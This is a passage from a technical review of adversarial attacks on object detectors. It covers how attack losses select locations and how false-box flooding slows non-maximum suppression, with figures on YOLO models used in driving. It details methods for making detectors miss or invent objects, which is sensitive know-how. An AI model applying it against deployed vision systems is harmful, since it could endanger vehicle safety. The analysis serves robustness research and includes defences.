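Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, rewrote both of TOG's objectness attacks using only box and class losses. Their vanishing attack still lowers the loss for an empty scene. Their fabrication attack lowers the loss for a crowded scene, which they build by taking the detector's predictions without the usual confidence threshold and treating each one as a certain object. Weak predictions then have a steep slope. For example, a prediction with a score of 0.02 has a loss of −log(0.02), whose slope has a size of 0.98. This avoids the weak gradient that TOG's fabrication attack has at low-scoring locations, as long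 as those locations are among the predictions used.

Yahn and colleagues tested these two versions only on transformer-based detectors, but they also ran their general attack, AFOG, on older one-stage detectors. AFOG combines the box and class losses with a learned map that strengthens the perturbation in some parts of the image and weakens it in others. With the same budget, AFOG was stronger than TOG on SSD300, reducing mAP to 0.50 compared with 0.86, but weaker on YOLOv3, reducing it to 2.28 compared with 0.56.

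The YOLOv3 result is surprising given how little Choi and Tian achieved with the box and class losses on YOLOv4. Yahn and colleagues don't specify how they computed the class loss for YOLOv3. If they used the detector's final score, which is objectness times class probability, their attack would have lowered objectness as well.

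## Which locations the attack loss should count, from 2020

An attack loss summed over every location includes many predictions that would never have become detections. In *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022) ran one COCO photograph through RetinaNet, which produced roughly 8 million class scores, one for each of 80 classes at about 100,000 anchors. Of these scores, 99.98% were 0.05 or lower, leaving about 1,600 above that.

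The low scores can still influence the perturbation. In a vanishing attack with cross-entropy, 8 million scores averaging 0.001 have a combined slope of 8,000, compared with 18 for 20 good boxes on a dog, each scoring 0.9. Much of the 8,000 probably cancels because gradients at distant locations are nearly unrelated, but part of each step still lowers scores that were already harmless.

### Four selection rules

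Write ℓᵢ for the loss at location i, p_ic for the score of class c there, and z_ic for the same score on the raw scale. An attacker can count:

- all locations: L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ
- only the set A of locations that training would assign to an object: L = Σ_{i in A} ℓᵢ
- only scores above a threshold t: L = Σᵢ Σ_c p_ic × [p_ic > t], where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise
- only the k highest scores in each class: L = Σ_c Σ_{i in top k of c} z_ic

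Chow and colleagues sum the loss over all locations in TOG's vanishing and fabrication attacks. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), on cameras in autonomous vehicles, also uses every candidate box, raising its confidence and shrinking it so that more boxes remain in the detector's output. Counting every location makes sense when the goal is to create false boxes, since the attacker can't know in advance which background locations will produce them.

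Counting only assigned locations concentrates the attack on real objects. It requires labels or, in their place, the detector's output on the clean image, and it leaves out unassigned neighbours that might still detect the object once the assigned boxes fail. A score threshold needs no labels, but if it is too high, no score passes and the gradient is zero. Taking the k highest-scoring locations always leaves something to attack, but in an image with two dogs, all k boxes may lie on the same dog.

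The gradient of any of these losses is a weighted sum of the gradients of the raw scores. Each selection rule is an extreme case of weighting because it gives the locations it leaves out a weight of zero. The shape of the loss determines the other weights, and can matter nearly as much as the selection.

### Locations that are already wrong

Researchers have studied this weighting most closely in segmentation. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that an untargeted attack with cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Lowering the probability of a pixel's true class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3 but doesn't change the output. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the loss by only 0.8, but can change the predicted class. According to Matyasko and colleagues, earlier researchers who relied on attacks with this flaw wrongly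 concluded that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers.

*SegPGD* (2022) splits the loss into correctly and wrongly classified pixels:

L = (1 − λ) × Σ_correct ℓᵢ + λ × Σ_wrong ℓᵢ

The attack's loss initially counts only correctly classified pixels, then gradually gives more weight to misclassified ones. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) explains that the misclassified pixels must be included again because a step that causes new errors can otherwise undo earlier ones.

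Matyasko and colleagues use a smoother weighting. They multiply the cross-entropy gradient, taken with respect to the probability p of the true class, by p^(1−q). By their approximation, the pixels with the most influence are then those with

p = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

This value is 0.8 for q = −3 and 0.5 for q = 0, and it falls to 0 as q approaches 1, where the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. They found that the best fixed q varied with the dataset, the network and the budget. Their attack therefore starts with a negative q, which focuses it on pixels the network classifies correctly with high confidence, and raises q towards 1. When every attack ran for 300 steps, theirs had the best average rank across three datasets, ahead of plain cross-entropy, SegPGD and three other weightings.

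SSD's classification loss has the same form as a segmentation loss, so the argument should apply to it too. But plain PGD already reduces an undefended SSD to an mAP of one or two, which leaves little room for improvement. Better weighting is more likely to help when the budget is small, the attack takes few steps, or the detector has been trained to resist attacks.

### Focal loss under attack

RetinaNet's focal loss changes the weights in a way that was meant for training. The consequences for an attacker given here are a derivation, since no published experiment seems to have isolated them. With γ = 2 and no class weight, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score has a size of

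(1 − pₜ)² × (1 − pₜ − 2 × pₜ × log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of the right answer. For cross-entropy it is simply 1 − pₜ.

| pₜ | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.590 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
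| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

A hundred thousand background locations with a pₜ of 0.99 have a combined focal loss slope of 0.3, the same as one location with a pₜ of 0.5. The slope rises steeply as the attack lowers pₜ. It equals the slope of cross-entropy at a pₜ just below 0.3 and is slightly larger at lower values.

A loss made of raw scores has a slope of 1 at every location. Whether an attacker gains by switching to it depends on the goal:

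- For fabrication, raw scores help most at the start, when focal loss gives most of the background almost no gradient. Once a false box scores above about 0.7, which means that pₜ is below 0.3, the two losses treat it much alike.
- For an untargeted attack, raw scores help against confident detections. An object with a score of 0.99 has about 1/100,000 of the weight of one with a score of 0.5 under focal loss, so the attack works mainly on the weak detections. This is the opposite of the weighting that Matyasko and colleagues found useful.
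- For vanishing, focal loss already works well, and there is little to gain by switching. Even 8 million background scores of 0.001 have a combined slope of only 0.02, compared with 1.1 for a single box at 0.9. Focal loss therefore does much the same job as a score threshold, while an unselected sum of raw scores would give every harmless score as much weight as the dog.

Raw scores also have no upper limit. Adding ten units to the score of one false box that the detector already reports increases the sum as much as adding two units to each of five boxes it doesn't yet report. An attacker can prevent this by capping each term or by dropping locations once they pass the detection threshold.

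The step rule also matters, because it can account for an apparent difference between attack losses. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes nothing. If every counted location had a pₜ of 0.99, focal loss, cross-entropy and raw scores would all produce the same step. In an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient, focal loss would also make the first steps tiny. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a related mistake in tests of a defended classifier. A loss based on differences between raw scores had seemed better than cross-entropy, but the attack code did not take the sign of the gradient. This put cross-entropy at a disadvantage, because the size of its gradient varied by several orders of magnitude.

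### Choosing locations by score

Score thresholds appeared early in attacks on anchor-free detectors. In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked CenterNet, which outputs a heatmap for each class and treats its peaks as the centres of objects. They first attacked only the peaks, but CenterNet kept detecting the same objects even after the class at every peak had changed. Sometimes a location next to the old peak became the new peak, and sometimes new peaks appeared in the upper and lower halves of a person. The new boxes overlapped the old ones enough to still count as correct.

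Liao and colleagues therefore counted every location with a score above 0.1, which includes many of these potential replacements. Their dense attack, DCA, groups the locations by class. For each class c, it computes the gradient g_c of the cross-entropy summed over that class's locations, and then combines the classes:

x ← x + (ε / M) × sign( Σ_c g_c / max|g_c| )

where M is the maximum number of steps. The division stops one class from dominating. If 300 locations on cars and 10 on a dog were simply added together, the cars would largely determine the perturbation. It doesn't balance objects within a class, so a large car can still outweigh a small one. After each step DCA drops the locations it has defeated. Unlike DAG, it never puts one back.

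| CenterNet backbone and dataset | Clean mAP | mAP under DCA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PASCAL VOC | 67 | 7 | 0.3 |
| DLA-34, PASCAL VOC | 77 | 5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, COCO | 29 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| DLA-34, COCO | 37 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The paper doesn't give the value of ε, but the reported root-mean-square change was only about 1.3 levels. Small objects were easier to attack than large ones. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because the attack has to defeat every high-scoring location, and a large object has more of them. They show the peaks-only attack failing in example images but give no mAP for it, so the paper doesn't show how much the lower threshold helps.

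They also report that DCA was 14 times faster than DAG. This compares DCA on CenterNet with DAG on Faster R-CNN, a slower detector, so it is weak evidence about the selection rule. They describe DAG as attacking one object at a time, but it sums over all its targets. DCA needs a separate gradient for each class in the image, so it should take more computation per step than a plain sum.

A sparse version of the attack reduced mAP to 6 and 11 on PASCAL VOC but took 20 and 92 seconds per image. It changed less than 1% of the pixels on average, but 2% to 12% in the paper's example images.

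Cilloni and colleagues also used a threshold, but did not group by class. Their Focused Attack aims to minimise the sum of all class scores above t, although the printed update adds the gradient, which would raise those scores. They tested it against SSD300, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO, with t = 0.5 and budgets of about 5 and 25 levels, and reported that it did more damage than FGSM or PGD. For SSD300 on PASCAL VOC they lowered t to 0.1, because often no scores remained above 0.5.

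| Detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Focused, one step | Focused, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 53.1 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.8 | 43.1 | 38.8 | 20.4 | 5.6 |

*mAP on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, in per cent.*

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of selection. Three other groups brought SSD below 5 using PGD with a budget of eight levels, but PGD left it at 53.1 in this comparison. Cilloni and colleagues don't state the budget for this test, but the image quality they report for PGD corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about ten levels, so a small budget can't explain the weak result. Their baseline may have used a poor loss or too few steps.

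The best threshold also depended on the number of steps. On Faster R-CNN, with a budget of about five levels, the five-step attack did the most damage with t near 0.5, and the one-step attack with t between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because a score stops counting once it falls below t, so with a high threshold a longer attack soon has no targets left, even though boxes scoring 0.7 remain.

The attack also sums probabilities, and the slope of a probability p with respect to its raw score is p × (1 − p). This slope is about 0.01 for a detection with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 for one at 0.5. Summing the raw scores of the selected outputs instead would give the strongest detections the same weight as the others.

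Selecting outputs saved very little time, since a backward pass takes about as long however many outputs the loss includes. Five steps of PGD on Faster R-CNN took 705 milliseconds, and five steps of the Focused Attack took between 672 and 691, a saving of at most 5%.

### Centre-ness as a second way to suppress a box

Because FCOS multiplies each class score by centre-ness, an attacker can hide a box by lowering either. For example, a location with a class score of 0.9 and a centre-ness of 0.8 has a final score of 0.72. To bring that below a threshold of 0.25, the attacker would have to lower the class logit by 3.0 or the centre-ness logit by 2.3. Lowering both together would take only 1.75 each.

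An attacker can target both factors by lowering the logarithm of the final score, which is log(class score) + log(centre-ness). With a class score of 0.9 and a centre-ness of 0.8, the slopes with respect to the raw scores, before the sigmoid, are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the gradient gives centre-ness twice the weight of the class score. A loss built from class scores alone affects centre-ness only through the shared features.

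An attack on centre-ness can also make NMS keep a box predicted near an object's edge instead of the central box it would usually keep. Suppose a central location and one near the edge both have a class score of 0.9, with centre-ness of 0.95 and 0.3. Multiplying class score by centre-ness gives final scores of 0.86 and 0.27. An attack that increases the error in centre-ness lowers it at the central location and raises it near the edge. If centre-ness becomes 0.5 and 0.6, the final scores become 0.45 and 0.54, and NMS keeps the edge location's box, which is usually less accurate.

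This is also a derivation. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the score of a version of FCOS for rotated objects from 78.7 to 4.9 on DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, but didn't attack centre-ness separately.

### A fixed number of boxes for each object

LGP, the attack by Li and colleagues, selects boxes separately for each object, so that objects with many candidate boxes don't crowd out those with few. On the clean image, it picks the five boxes with the highest IoU and the five with the highest scores for each object. At every later step, it finds the current boxes that best match those ten. This tracking addresses a problem that Liao and colleagues also met, in which a nearby box replaces the attacked one.

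The attack loss has three parts. One resizes the selected boxes, shrinking their width and height to a tenth on COCO or tripling them on DOTA. Another moves the boxes away from the object, and the last pushes their class towards background. LGP minimises this loss plus a distortion penalty, with no fixed ε. The penalty is weaker near the centres of objects, so the changes concentrate there. LGP takes 50 steps by default.

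Li and colleagues attacked sixteen detectors with nearly the same settings. Among the one-stage detectors on COCO, mAP fell from 51.8 to 5.9 for TOOD and from 51.3 to 11.2 for VFNet. On DOTA, the mAP of a rotated RetinaNet fell from 74.7 to 10.2. These attacks used the true labels. TOOD's mAP fell further, to 2.1, when the attack instead used the detector's own predictions on clean images, so a lack of labels needn't weaken the attack.

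They compared LGP with TOG's vanishing attack and with CWA, the class-weighted attack of Chen and colleagues, on two one-stage detectors, RepPoints and S²A-Net. RepPoints, which they tested on COCO, is anchor-free, and S²A-Net finds rotated objects in aerial images.

| Attack | Boxes counted, RepPoints | mAP | Seconds | Boxes counted, S²A-Net | mAP | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA | 4,008 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 3,313 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
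| TOG | 1,002 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 5,344 | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| LGP, 10 steps | 100 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 287 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| LGP, 50 steps | 100 | 5.0 | 21.3 | 287 | 5.2 | 28.1 |

*mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5; seconds are per image. The clean score of S²A-Net was 81.2. The paper gives that of RepPoints as both 49.0 and 51.8.*

Counting fewer boxes made LGP slower, because at each step it has to search thousands of candidates for the ones it is tracking. On RepPoints, CWA counted 40 times as many boxes as LGP and did more damage in less than half the time. LGP did better on S²A-Net. The attacks also differ in their losses, limits and steps, so box selection alone can't explain either result.

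Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on two-stage detectors, changing only the boxes that LGP started from.

| Boxes counted | Faster R-CNN | Oriented R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 51.0 | 83.3 |
| Selected boxes | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| All boxes before NMS | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Final detections only | 3.2 | 9.8 |

*mAP in per cent.*

Selecting boxes worked about two points better than counting all of them. Using only the final detections worked worst, probably because NMS leaves about one box per object, and another can replace it at the next step. But ten boxes per object aren't always enough. On RoI Transformer, another two-stage detector, choosing 5, 25 and 50 boxes by IoU reduced mAP to 20.8, 16.0 and 9.0, respectively. The attack needs to cover the boxes that could replace a failed detection, and their number varies between detectors.

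*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which concerns visible patches, lowers IoU as well as scores. It selects the boxes with the highest product of objectness and class score. The paper notes that lowering only the scores can leave a looser box with a moderate score as the final detection. Lowering only the IoU failed even on a single image, because IoU stopped falling at about 0.6 and the scores stayed high.

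### Restricting the pixels instead of the locations

Even when the loss counts only boxes on objects, the perturbation can spread beyond those objects, because each prediction also depends on the surrounding pixels. Li and colleagues tested a hard mask that allows changes only inside the objects' boxes. With the mask, mAP on Oriented R-CNN rose from 10.0 to 54.4 under a PGD attack on localisation and from 4.0 to 19.0 under LGP, so both attacks were weaker. Yang and colleagues had improved their attack on a face detector by erasing distant changes, but the areas they kept extended well beyond small faces. A mask that stops at the edge of the box also removes useful changes to the surrounding context.

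Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, nevertheless got strong results with such a mask. They use the detector's whole training loss, so they don't select locations at all, and multiply its gradient by a mask M:

x ← x + λ × ∇ₓL × M

The mask M is the sum of the boxes that the detector currently predicts, so pixels where two boxes overlap change twice as fast. If a false box appears, its area is added to the mask at the next step. The attack stops when no boxes remain, or when it reaches a chosen distortion, success rate or number of steps.

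On COCO, the attack cut the mAP of five sizes of YOLOv8, which started between 25.0 and 40.0, to below 0.1. It cut RetinaNet's mAP from 22.9 to 0.3 and Faster R-CNN's from 27.9 to 0.1. RetinaNet's usual training loss is focal loss, and if Pham and colleagues used it, it gave the detector little protection. They didn't try another loss on RetinaNet or run the attack without the mask, so the results don't show how much the loss or the mask contributed.

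Two features of the tests make these scores look more impressive than they are. First, Pham and colleagues discarded every box scoring below 0.5, so the attack only had to push detections below that threshold. In one of their examples, a detector that reported nothing at a threshold of 0.5 still reported some inaccurate boxes at 0.25. Second, they measure distortion as one minus the correlation between the clean and perturbed images, which can make the change sound smaller than it is. They report success rates above 80% at a distortion of 10%. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the image and the image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, a distortion of 10% corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 29 levels.

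The attack needed more steps for larger models and for overlapping objects. One image with separate objects took 90 steps, and one with an orange inside a person's box took about 580. Pham and colleagues report no saving in computation, and the mask can't save much because the attack still computes the full gradient before discarding part of it.

### Tests on current detectors

No published study seems to have compared these selection rules on current one-stage detectors with the same budget and number of steps. The largest recent benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 61 detectors. It tests segmentation models with SegPGD and another attack that reweights pixels, but it tests detectors only with PGD and a close relative, because attacks designed for detectors would need adapting to each architecture.

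Using the same attack on every detector seems fair for the benchmark's stated aim of comparing them, but if that attack maximises each detector's own training loss, it weights locations differently from one detector to the next. A detector trained with focal loss could then appear more robust than one trained with cross-entropy simply because maximising its loss is a less effective way to attack it.

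Detectors with one-to-one heads, such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26, are trained to give each object one high-scoring box. A rule that counts assigned locations, or locations scoring above 0.5, might therefore count only that box. Attacks on CenterNet suggest that a neighbouring box could replace it as soon as the first box's score falls. An attacker would probably have to include the neighbours from the first step, while their scores are still low.

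## Flooding the detector with false boxes to slow it down, 2019 to 2026

An attacker can also use false boxes to slow a detector down. The network takes the same time on every image, but NMS takes longer when more candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold. In a latency attack, the attacker therefore tries to push as many candidates as possible above the threshold, wherever they are. TOG's fabrication attack is very similar, but Chow and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, not the delay.

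### Boxes too small to merge

The first attack on non-maximum suppression (NMS) was meant to ruin accuracy. *Daedalus* (2019) describes perturbations that shrink the candidate boxes until duplicates overlap too little for NMS to remove them, so the detector's output fills with false positives. For example, NMS would delete one of two 100 × 100 pixel boxes whose centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally. If both shrink to 20 × 20 pixels around the same centres, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both.

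The boxes can be slightly larger than that. On a feature map with a spacing of 8 pixels, two boxes of equal size at neighbouring locations have an IoU of (w − 8)/(w + 8), where w is their width. This is below a cut-off of 0.45 when w is less than about 21 pixels.

The Daedalus loss is designed to raise the boxes' confidence, reduce their area and reduce the IoU between pairs of boxes. The IoU term is slow to compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) needed about 145 minutes to perturb ten images with Daedalus, even though it tracks only some of the boxes. Daedalus brought mAP below 0.1%, but it produced only about 1,500 candidates per image, and later attacks produced more than ten times as many.

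### Phantom Sponges

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, made delay the goal. They trained a universal perturbation for driving images, and they wanted the detector to keep finding the real objects so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- L_objects = (1/|C|) × Σ (T − objectness × target class score), summed over the candidates still below the confidence threshold T
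- L_area = the average of width × height over the candidates above T
- L_keep = the average of (1 − best IoU), where each detection from the clean image is compared with the detections on the perturbed image

Here |C| is the total number of candidates. A box stops contributing to the first loss once its score passes the threshold T. With T = 0.25, raising a score from 0.20 to 0.26 helps the attacker, but raising it further to 0.90 does not, so the perturbation goes toward getting new boxes past the threshold. The area loss separates the boxes, which makes room for more of them.

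The target class, usually "car", matters because some versions of NMS process each class separately. If 19,000 boxes are all labelled as cars, NMS may have to compare 180 million pairs, but only 18 million if the boxes are spread evenly over ten classes. Other versions process all classes together, and Shapira and colleagues found that the choice of class made little difference for those.

In the worst case, the work NMS does grows with the square of the number of candidates, n, rather than factorially, as they describe it. If NMS never deletes a box, it compares the first box with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on, for a total of n × (n − 1)/2 comparisons.

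The losses for adding boxes and keeping detections conflict. On YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, the strongest setting sent 19,200 candidates to NMS but left only 18% of the original objects detected. A setting that gave more weight to L_keep produced 13,800 candidates with 56% recall. With a smaller budget as well, the attack produced 9,000 candidates with 77% recall and increased total processing time by 45%. At this setting, the perturbation concentrated its false boxes near the image edges, where driving scenes contain few objects. On the more varied images of PASCAL VOC, the same setting produced only 3,000 candidates, with 72% recall.

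The larger budget was an L2 norm of 70. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 640 × 640 image, this is a root-mean-square change of about 16 levels, twice the usual L∞ budget of eight.

In a test on video, the strongest setting raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second. Almost all of the increase came from NMS, whose time rose from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds.

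In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues later changed the area loss to lower IoU more directly. They reported that NMS time on YOLOv5s increased by up to 550%.

### Overload: count the candidates, ignore the overlap

Chen and colleagues questioned whether it was worth making the boxes small and separate. They timed NMS on synthetic boxes and found that the time stayed flat for small numbers of candidates and then grew roughly with their square. They summarised the growth as

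time = s × ( |C|² + |B| × |C| )

where |C| is the number of candidates that enter NMS, |B| is the number that survive it, and s depends on the hardware. Even if every candidate survives, so that |B| = |C|, the time only doubles. Adding candidates can increase it far more.

In the textbook version of NMS, deleting a box saves all its later comparisons. The common GPU version computes the IoU of every pair before deleting any boxes, so early deletions save little. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with perturbed images on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. When they set the IoU cut-off so that NMS deleted every overlapping box, the median image took 200 milliseconds and 550 of 20,579 candidates survived. When they set it so that NMS deleted nothing, the median was 245 milliseconds and all 24,381 candidates survived. The second setting left 44 times as many boxes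 but took less than a quarter longer, and some of the extra time came from the extra candidates.

Their attack, Overload, therefore drops the area and IoU losses and only raises confidence. It adds a method called spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a weight W:

x ← x + η × W × ∇ₓL

Here η is the step size. A cell's weight falls when it already contains many boxes or when further steps don't add more, so the attack perturbs emptier parts of the image more strongly. Unlike Phantom Sponges, the attack computes a separate perturbation for each image.

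YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image, and Overload lifted more than 20,000 of them above the threshold in over 90% of the images tested on YOLOv5s. The average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX and from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

Adding the area loss back increased the time to craft 16 perturbed images from 180 to 240 seconds without improving the attack. Adding the pairwise IoU loss exhausted the GPU's 32 gigabytes of memory. Even without these losses, Overload needs about 11 seconds per image, so it can't perturb live video frame by frame.

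Chen and colleagues report about 20,000 candidates and 44% recall for Overload with an L2 budget of 15, compared with 19,000 candidates and 18% recall for Phantom Sponges with a budget of 70. They caution against reading much into the comparison because the attacks have different goals. Much of Overload's advantage probably comes from tailoring the perturbation to each image. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2026) adapted Overload to produce a universal perturbation. This version yielded 15,400 candidates and 4.5% recall, fewer candidates and lower recall than Phantom Sponges.

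### Why 36,000 times as many pairs take 2.7 times as long

Xia and colleagues' own attack, Groundswell, replaces the L_keep loss with a mask. They found that the middle 30% of driving images contained over 71% of the objects, so Groundswell can leave a horizontal band there unperturbed. A setting from 0 to 0.8 controls the share of objects the band should contain. The mask gives about the same balance of candidates and recall as L_keep, but each pass through the training images takes about 50 seconds instead of 250.

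| Detector | Perturbation | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | None | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100 |
| YOLOv5s | Whole image | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv5s | Middle band spared | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3 |
| YOLOv8s | None | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100 |
| YOLOv8s | Whole image | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21.2 |
| YOLOv8s | Middle band spared | 4,400 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 69.6 |
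| YOLOv11s | None | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100 |
| YOLOv11s | Whole image | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv11s | Middle band spared | 6,200 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 50.1 |

*Times in milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. Recall is the percentage of objects found on the clean image that the detector still finds. "Middle band spared" is the setting of 0.8.*

On YOLOv5s, the whole-image attack raises the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs rises from

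101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050

to

19,000 × 18,999 / 2 ≈ 180 million

This is about 36,000 times as many pairs, yet NMS takes only 18 times as long and the whole detector 2.7 times as long.

The main reason is that comparing boxes takes almost none of the time on a clean image. Suppose the original 1.7 milliseconds of NMS is all fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the GPU. Comparing the 180 million pairs then takes the other 29 milliseconds, or about 0.16 nanoseconds per pair, which is possible because the GPU computes many IoUs in parallel. At that rate, the original 5,050 pairs take less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so comparing 36,000 times as many adds only 29 milliseconds.

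The relative slowdown is even smaller for the detector as a whole, because the attack doesn't slow preprocessing or the network, which account for most of the 15.2 milliseconds on a clean image. The published times are slightly inconsistent, since NMS time rose by 29.0 milliseconds and total time by only 26.2, but the difference is too small to change the explanation.

The table also shows why newer detectors slow down less. YOLOv8 makes one prediction per location, where YOLOv5 makes three, so it has only 8,400 candidates at this image size. Even if all of them passed the threshold, they would add only about 6 milliseconds at the rate estimated for YOLOv5s. The attack on YOLOv8s already used 6,400 of the 8,400, so a better perturbation couldn't make the detector much slower on this GPU.

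Xia and colleagues say that candidates on YOLOv5s increased more than 300-fold and time increased by about 250%. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that Xia and colleagues' own measurements give about 188-fold and 172%.

Whether a delay of 26 milliseconds matters depends on the time available, which Xia and colleagues limit to 30 milliseconds for highly automated driving. On the RTX 3090, only the stronger settings exceed this limit, and the setting that leaves out the middle band doesn't. The whole-image attack also makes the detector miss 82% of the objects it would otherwise find, which is probably a more serious problem for a car than the delay. An attacker who wants to avoid obvious detection failures has to accept a much smaller delay.

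### The dispute over practicality

Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, argued that these attacks have very little effect in realistic conditions. They built an evaluation framework, EVADE, and applied it to the four attacks with public code, which were Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Beyond PhantomSponges. Their tests covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three file formats for deploying a model. They also tested quantised models, which store their weights as 8-bit integers to save time and memory.

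The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions, or between different sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model is in use. They still worked after the model was converted to another file format, and Overload also worked after quantisation. Both changes keep the weights nearly the same, so a perturbation computed for the original model should still work.

Shapira and colleagues' own results show the same failure between versions. A perturbation trained on YOLOv5s flooded that model but sent only 10 candidates to NMS in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4. Recall in these two models fell to 10% and 5%, so they missed most objects. Training one perturbation on all three models raised the counts to between 11,800 and 14,500, but the attacker then had access to every model tested.

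Evidence conflicts on whether these attacks transfer between datasets. Monteuuis and colleagues found that universal perturbations stopped working even between two driving datasets. Shapira and colleagues had trained their perturbation on one driving dataset, BDD, and it slowed the processing of video from another, LISA, from about 40 to 16 frames per second.

EVADE bases its conclusion about delay mainly on how many candidate boxes can reach NMS, which Monteuuis and colleagues put at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. These limits are close to the 25,200 and 8,400 boxes that the networks predict for a 640-pixel image, so they probably reflect the design of the prediction layers. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on different numbers of synthetic boxes and compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, exceeding these budgets required more boxes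 than an attack could produce. When it ran on a CPU, NMS could take up to two seconds under an attack on YOLOv5 but less than half a second under one on YOLOv8.

In their survey, Gu and Gao accept much of this but question two parts of the evidence. The conclusion about hardware comes from combining timing curves with time budgets, not from directly measuring each attack on each platform. The simplest defence in the study limits the wrong quantity.

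That defence lowers max_det, the maximum number of final detections, from 300 to 10. In the widely used Ultralytics software, NMS compares up to 30,000 candidates before cutting the surviving boxes to max_det. Lowering the limit reduced final detections under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, so the next program in the system receives fewer boxes. But a limit of 10 guarantees at most 10 detections however much work NMS does, so the test doesn't show that NMS became faster. Gu and colleagues call max_det an emission cap, as opposed to an admission cap, which limits the candidates that enter NMS.

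The conclusion also depends on the time budget. A system that processes 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds per frame, much less than 100. In Groundswell's measurements on the RTX 3090, YOLOv5s exceeds 33 milliseconds at between 15,000 and 17,000 candidates, while YOLOv8s can't produce that many.

Chen and colleagues measured 230 milliseconds for YOLOv5 on the slower Jetson NX, which exceeds even a budget of 100 milliseconds. This conflicts with EVADE's general conclusion about GPUs, though differences in the boards or the NMS software could explain the conflict. The number of candidates is decisive on slower hardware too. With the still smaller YOLOv5n, individual images took 22.6 milliseconds with 11,925 candidates, 39.8 with 16,405 and 128.9 with 22,363.

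The threat appears narrower than the early papers suggested. An attacker who has the exact weights can seriously delay YOLOv5 on a small computer or a system that runs NMS on a CPU. For YOLOv8 and later versions on a desktop GPU, the measured delays are a few milliseconds.

*Steal Now and Attack Later*, an attack listed in Gu and Gao's survey, doesn't need the target's weights. It builds images from components collected in advance, and these images created false objects in several detectors and in Google's commercial vision service. The survey doesn't report processing times for the attack on a deployed device, so the attack is evidence that false boxes can transfer, but not that they cause delay.

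### Limiting the candidates

An admission cap is the most direct defence, because it limits the number of comparisons whatever the perturbation does. With a cap of 1,000 candidates, NMS compares at most 499,500 pairs, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds beyond the fixed overhead at the rate estimated from Groundswell. Clean driving images produced only about 50 to 100 candidates for NMS in these tests, so the cap would rarely affect them.

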